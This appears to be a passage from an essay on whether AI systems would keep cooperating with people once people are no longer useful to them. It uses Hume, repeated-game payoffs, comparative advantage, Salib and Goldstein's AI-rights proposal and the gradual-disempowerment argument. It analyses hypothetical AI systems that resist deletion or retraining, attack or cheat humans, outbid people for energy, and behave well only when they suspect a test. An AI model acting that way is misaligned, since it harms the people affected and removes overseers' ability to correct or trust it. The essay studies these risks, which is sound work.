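The philosopher David Hume considers a similar case in *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), with people as the stronger side. He imagines a species of rational creatures so weak in body and mind that they can't resist people or make them "feel the effects of" the creatures' resentment. Hume thinks common humanity would require people to give these creatures "gentle usage", but people would owe them no justice, so only human compassion would protect them. The creatures could not really own anything, because they would have to hand over whatever people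 wanted.

Hume thinks rules of justice, such as those on property and promises, exist only because they are useful. Goods are scarce and people favour themselves and their friends, so everyone gains if they all respect each other's possessions. But a side that can take what it likes without consequences gains nothing by holding back. Hume adds that extreme abundance would also make the rules unnecessary. Even if machines made the world rich, however, goods could still be scarce, because abundance depends on wants as well as on goods, and a machine could want more of something without limit.

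Hume's creatures are powerless, but they could still be useful, since he expects "servile obedience" from them. Licklider's caveat is about whether people remain useful, while Hume's argument is about whether they can enforce their interests. If Hume is right, people who no longer improved the machines' thinking could still expect justice while they controlled the power stations, just as a hostile neighbour with an army gets a hearing. Once they had lost every means of making trouble, they could not expect it even if they were still useful, as a draught horse is. Butler hoped at first that machines would be kind to people because they needed them, but that need would mainly give machines a reason to keep people alive and working.

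Hume's examples suggest that compassion is a weak check. He says that Europeans, tempted by their great superiority, imagined themselves in this relation to the peoples they colonised and threw off the restraints of both justice and humanity. His remarks on women are more encouraging, though patronising. He writes that in many nations men have had the force to keep women in something like slavery, but only "when united", and that women have commonly managed to "break the confederacy" by charming them. People might similarly be safer among stronger machines that disagreed with one another, if some of the machines took their side.

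Most people today would reject part of Hume's argument, because they think a newborn baby has rights even though nobody has reason to fear its resentment. A machine that reasoned well about ethics might agree with them and conclude that it owed people justice too. If it didn't, people as weak as Hume's creatures would have no way to make it behave justly.

### When it pays to keep cooperating

Game theory gives a more exact version of the idea that the strong behave well as long as it benefits them. Suppose a machine and a person deal with each other repeatedly, and each permanently stops cooperating if the other cheats. The machine gets R each round that both cooperate. If it cheats, it gets a larger amount, T, for one round, and from then on only P, the amount it can get alone. The discount factor, δ, measures how much the machine values the next round compared with this one. At δ = 0.9,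 a payoff of 10 in the next round is worth 9 now.

Cooperating for ever is worth R/(1 − δ) to the machine, and cheating is worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good if

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

| What the machine gets alone (P) | Lowest δ at which cooperation pays, with T = 5 and R = 3 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 2.5 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 1 |

In these terms, a machine outgrows its partner as P rises towards R. The higher P is, the more patient the machine must be for cooperation to be worthwhile. When P reaches R, the machine does as well alone as with people, and it will cheat if it discounts the future at all.

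Greater power alone does not have this effect. If a machine became ten times as productive at everything, so that T, R and P were 50, 30 and 10, the threshold would still be 0.5. The threshold depends on how much the machine would lose by working alone compared with what it could gain by cheating once.

The person's threshold may move the other way. Someone who has come to rely on the machine might get nothing by going alone, and setting P to 0 lowers that person's threshold from 0.5 to 0.4. Growing dependence therefore makes the person a more reliable partner without making the machine more reliable.

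Cooperation can also break down early if the machine expects to stop needing people soon. If the chance of this is one in five each round, the machine should multiply its discount factor by 0.8. With a δ of 0.95, its effective δ is then 0.76, which is too low to sustain cooperation when P is 2.5. A known final date is worse still, because neither side has anything to lose by cheating in the last round. Neither then has a reason to cooperate in the round before it, and so on back to the start. Licklider's vagueness about whether the interim would last 10 years or 500 was helpful here.

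People can influence the numbers in the formula. P is what the machine gets after cooperation breaks down, and even a machine that could do all its own thinking would get very little if people cut off its electricity. A machine that cared about people would also gain something from cooperating that it could not get alone, so R, its payoff from cooperating, could stay above P however capable it became.

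### Work for a partner who is worse at everything

R can also stay above P because of comparative advantage. Someone has a comparative advantage in a task if they give up less than others do by spending time on it, even if they are worse at it. Herbert Simon, who helped make the general problem solver that Licklider cited, applied this idea to computers in "The Corporation: Will It Be Managed by Machines?", published in 1960, the same year as Licklider's essay. *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (Langlois, 2002) quotes Simon's essay at length.

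Simon predicted that machines would be technically able to replace people in every function of an organisation in much less than 25 years, but he didn't think they would necessarily do so. If computers were 1,000 times as fast as bookkeepers at arithmetic but only 100 times as fast as stenographers at taking dictation, he expected a smaller share of people to work as bookkeepers and a larger share as stenographers. Likewise, computers would make the investment decisions and executives would handle employees' grievances. Simon was far too optimistic about the date, but that doesn't affect his argument that people would still have jobs even if machines outdid them at everything.

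By 1965 Simon was using the principle of comparative advantage to reassure people who feared that machines would replace them. The principle implies, according to Principia Cybernetica Web's *Principle of Comparative Advantage*, that people and machines can both be fully employed, whatever their relative productivity, but it doesn't determine what the jobs will pay.

Suppose a machine can write 100 reports an hour and a person can write 5. An hour of the person's work then saves the machine three minutes, which it can use for something more valuable. The machine gains by hiring the person if the wage, plus the time it spends giving instructions and correcting mistakes, is worth less than those three minutes. If the instructions and corrections alone take more than three minutes, the two won't trade at any wage. If the machine speeds up to 1,000 reports an hour, the instructions and corrections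 have to take less than 18 seconds.

The wage depends on what the machine's time is worth. If an hour of it brings in $300, the person could earn up to $15 an hour before coordination costs. But if anyone can rent another such machine for $2 an hour, nobody will pay more than 10 cents for an hour of the person's work. Comparative advantage ensures that both sides can gain from some trade if coordination is cheap enough, but the person's gain may be too small to live on.

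Langlois thinks people's place is fairly secure for another reason. He expects it to keep making economic sense to build machines that are very good at well-defined tasks and poor at everything else. Machines would take on routine work, and people would move into work that involves judgement, surprises or moving around untidy places. That was reasonable in 2002, but the leading AI systems of 2026 are general models, and the same one may write a report, decide who should read it and answer the complaints. Simon's view that eyes, hands and legs would be harder to replace than problem-solving has held up better.

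### Peace through trade

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) proposes that people protect themselves from AI by trading with it. The paper considers AI systems that can plan, have goals that people don't share, and are strong enough to threaten people but not to win without losses. Under present law, such a system is its owner's property. The owner has good reason to delete or retrain it, and the system has good reason to prevent this. In the paper's model, each side gets 3,000 if both leave the other alone and 1,000 if both attack. If only one attacks, the attacker gets 5,000 and the victim gets nothing. Each side therefore does better by attacking, whatever the other does.

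A contract not to attack would be useless, because after a successful attack there might be no court left to enforce it. Salib and Goldstein would instead let AI systems make ordinary contracts, own property and sue for damage, as corporations already can. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time, for example. Each bargain is small enough for a court to enforce. In their model, it brings each side a payoff of 3, so after 1,667 bargains each has more than the 5,000 it could have got by attacking. Salib and Goldstein don't think a promise not to delete AI systems would be enough. People would have to give something up to keep it, and it would create nothing new to share, so an AI would expect them to break it.

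Salib and Goldstein's result depends more on patience than they suggest. They leave out discounting, saying in a note that it would generally just mean more rounds. But a discounted stream of payments has a finite total value. At δ = 0.99, receiving 3 in every round for ever is worth only 300, and no number of extra rounds will raise it to 5,000. Reaching 5,000 requires a δ above 0.9994. If the two sides make a bargain every day, a machine could meet that threshold while valuing next year almost 20 per cent less than this one. With one bargain a year, it would need almost perfect patience. Salib and Goldstein's plan therefore needs frequent trade as well as the right to trade.

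Salib and Goldstein also make an argument that doesn't depend on a long future. If a war would destroy a fifth of all resources and each side had an even chance of winning, each could expect 40 per cent of the original total. Both would do better with any peaceful division that gave each more than that. By the same arithmetic, if a machine pulled ahead and had a 95 per cent chance of winning, it could expect 76 per cent from a war and people could expect 4. The two sides could still agree on peace, but people would get between 4 and 24 per cent.

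Even with trade, each side may attack if it expects the other to. Salib and Goldstein therefore want governments to grant the rights early, while people could still gain more by using AI without granting them. Giving up that advantage would show that people meant to cooperate. The historical evidence they cite is mildly favourable. In one review, about twice as many studies linked trade with peace as with conflict. But those studies covered trade between humans, where neither side was becoming able to do without the other entirely.

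Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that the plan would fail with a powerful enough AI, which could win with almost no losses and would have nothing to gain from trade. The plan might also fail sooner, depending on what the AI is short of. In one of their examples, a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour could do her taxes in half an hour, but she pays an accountant $300 to spend an hour on them because her own time is limited. An AI can copy itself, so its limit is more likely to be chips or energy. If an AI whose only goal was to find prime numbers ran short of chips, it might pay people to look after its servers, since people can live without advanced chips. If it ran short of energy, feeding people would use up what it needed, and it would do better to let them "starve in the dark". Salib and Goldstein reply that a very capable AI might remove the shortage, perhaps by building fusion reactors.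 That is possible, but people also need land and materials, and competition for either could still make the plan fail.

People might also live by selling or renting out what they own. Salib and Goldstein think sales would help only until the AI had bought what it wanted. Rents could last longer, but only if the AI continued to respect people's ownership, and Hume points out that the weak hold their possessions only by permission of the strong.

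Some of Salib and Goldstein's remedies would artificially preserve people's usefulness or power. The law could bar AI systems from getting better at tasks that people still do better. People could also build a device that would cripple the production of advanced chips if AI attacked. The device would give people what Hume's creatures lack, a way to make their resentment felt, but as a deterrent it has little to do with partnership.

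### Institutions that need their people

People could lose a great deal without any machine attacking them or breaking an agreement. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because people steer them, for instance by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. These systems also can't run without people's work, so whoever is in charge has a reason to keep people healthy, educated and reasonably content. Kulveit and colleagues say it is hard to tell how much this dependence matters because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

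In the United States, payments for labour have made up about 60 per cent of national income for over a century, and consumer spending about 70 per cent. A person can easily buy a coffee because many strangers gain by supplying it to someone with money, which usually comes from work. States need people to pay taxes, serve as soldiers and obey the law day to day, which helps to explain why even autocrats have paid for schools. A government that lived mainly on taxes from AI profits would have less reason to listen to its citizens.

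Competition would drive the change. A firm that insisted on human oversight would lose business to one that didn't, and people would stop training for work they expected machines to take over, which would make the machines more necessary. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome, in which people stay rich but lose influence, and a worse one, in which machines outbid them for land and energy until they can't afford necessities. In their simplified model, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete, so rising wages would not be a reliable sign of safety.

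In this account, the partner that stops needing people is an economy or a state, even though people may still hold many of the top posts. Making each AI system do what its owner wants would not solve the problem. Relational alignment would not solve it either if it deals only with one person and one machine, because an assistant could be devoted to someone whom no employer or government still needed.

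Institutions may depend less on people's usefulness than Kulveit and colleagues suppose. Pensioners do little paid work, yet many democracies support them generously, partly because they vote. Norway remained a democracy after finding large oil reserves in 1969, although the oil gave the state a lot of money. Good institutions can evidently survive some loss of dependence on their citizens. But pensioners have children who work, and Norway still runs mostly on human labour, so these examples don't show what would happen if hardly anyone's work mattered.

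*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this scenario along with a similar one by Kasirzadeh. It first objects that such accounts assume AI will keep advancing without interruption while people gradually lose power. That assumption needs defending, because AI depends on chip factories, power grids and investors, and these depend on a working society. If millions of people lost their incomes, government action or unrest might halt the technology. An interruption could give people time to recover some influence. However, Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to use their growing wealth to shape policy and public opinion, which would make a deliberate halt harder the longer people waited.

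*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) treats the same scenario as a risk management problem. No single system or event causes the harm, so much of the remedy would have to come later, through managing how society adopts AI and making sure people can meet their needs. This is sensible, but it requires someone to keep providing for people who no longer contribute to production, for some reason other than their usefulness.

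### Care, promises and character

People often do have such reasons. The most obvious is care, which Hinton hopes to give machines, but the human record is mixed. Salib and Goldstein point to factory farming, which is legal and common although the animals can suffer, and which many consumers will pay little to improve. A laying hen is more useful than an elderly pet dog, yet the dog usually lives much better. People's need for eggs has made hens extremely numerous without giving them good lives. Being needed is therefore not enough to ensure decent treatment, and the dog shows that it isn't always necessary.

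A promise can also keep a partnership going after one side stops being useful, since people make promises to bind themselves for times when keeping them may be inconvenient. Couples who marry "in sickness and in health" promise to stay even if one of them can no longer contribute. If machines could make and keep promises, people could agree terms with them while people still had something to offer. Hume thought the duty to keep promises rested on the usefulness of mutual trust, so on his view a promise to a powerless creature would have little force. But a firm that pays its pensioners shows its current employees that it keeps its word, even though the pensioners no longer work for it. Similarly, a machine might keep a promise to people because other machines were watching and it needed their trust. If it expected better machines to outgrow it, it would also have reason to support a custom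 of treating the outgrown well.

These motives are still self-interested, but they can apply even when people aren't useful. They apply only if other machines see one that breaks a promise to people as untrustworthy in general. Machines might instead keep their promises to one another but not to people, much as Hume describes families following rules among themselves without extending them to the rest of mankind.

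Character would be more reliable, if developers could produce it. A machine with the right character would keep its word even when nobody was watching and it had nothing to gain. Good's condition that the ultraintelligent machine be docile concerned its character, although he didn't explain what would keep it docile. Salib and Goldstein mention a proposal by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues to train AI systems that want to obey the law. Their own plan is for courts to fine AI systems or restrict what they may do, so that obeying is in the systems' interest. Both methods could be used together for a time, but courts can't restrain a machine too strong to punish, so whether it obeyed would then depend on what it wanted.

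Long and mutually beneficial cooperation can't give a machine these motives, and it gives people little evidence of whether the machine has them. While people are useful, a machine that cares about them will behave much like one that merely benefits from them. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to build trust during the interim, because the most important difference may not show until the interim is over.

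Usefulness does give people bargaining power for a while, and they can use it to shape institutions. They might keep legal ownership of the power supply, insist on courts and elections that machines can't override, and rely on several independent machines instead of one. These arrangements would have to last after people had lost their bargaining power. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, this is hard, because institutions have served people partly because they depended on them. Good institutions and good motives in machines therefore depend on each other. Well-meaning machines would help keep the institutions working for people, and the institutions would limit the damage if some machines did not mean well.

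### What would count as evidence

Researchers can't yet observe machines that have no use for people, but they can vary how useful a partner is. They could give an AI agent a long task alongside a weaker partner, with payoffs that the agent has learned to pursue. They would hold the payoff for cheating a cooperator (T) at 5 and the payoff for mutual cooperation (R) at 3, and raise the payoff for mutual cheating (P) in steps from 1 to 4. An agent that cooperates only to earn higher payoffs should begin to cheat once P passes a level that depends on how much the agent values future payoffs, and in any case before P reaches 4. If it still cooperates at 4, it has some other reason, such as concern for its partner or a habit left over from training.

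To tell these apart, the researchers could change the partner's needs without changing the payoffs. An agent that cares should make more effort when its partner would suffer more, whereas an agent acting from habit would probably make the same effort. The researchers should also let the agent believe that nobody will find out if it cheats, and repeat the test after further training and with more capable models. An agent that suspects a test has reason to behave well whatever its motives, so cheating would be stronger evidence of its motives than loyalty. Loyalty would be more convincing if the agent's internal workings also showed that it had not recognised the test.

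Testing Salib and Goldstein's plan would take a different experiment. Researchers could train copies of one model to pursue a goal of their own, then offer half of them small bargains and always honour them. If those copies tried to evade shutdown less often than the others, trade would have done some good. The researchers could then make people's help worthless to the copies. If the peaceful behaviour stopped, that would confirm that it had depended on needing people, as Salib and Goldstein expect.

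The evidence on institutions will have to come from history. As AI takes over work, labour's share of income will probably fall much faster in some countries than in others. If governments in the countries where it fell fastest kept funding schools and hospitals for several decades, and could still be voted out, Kulveit and colleagues would have overestimated the importance of need. If voters there lost influence even though the constitution hadn't changed, that would support their argument. Researchers would have to allow for wealth, because a state that grew rich on AI profits could afford to be generous for years after it stopped needing its citizens.

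No experiment can include a machine that people cannot harm, because the people running the experiment must still be able to switch the machine off.
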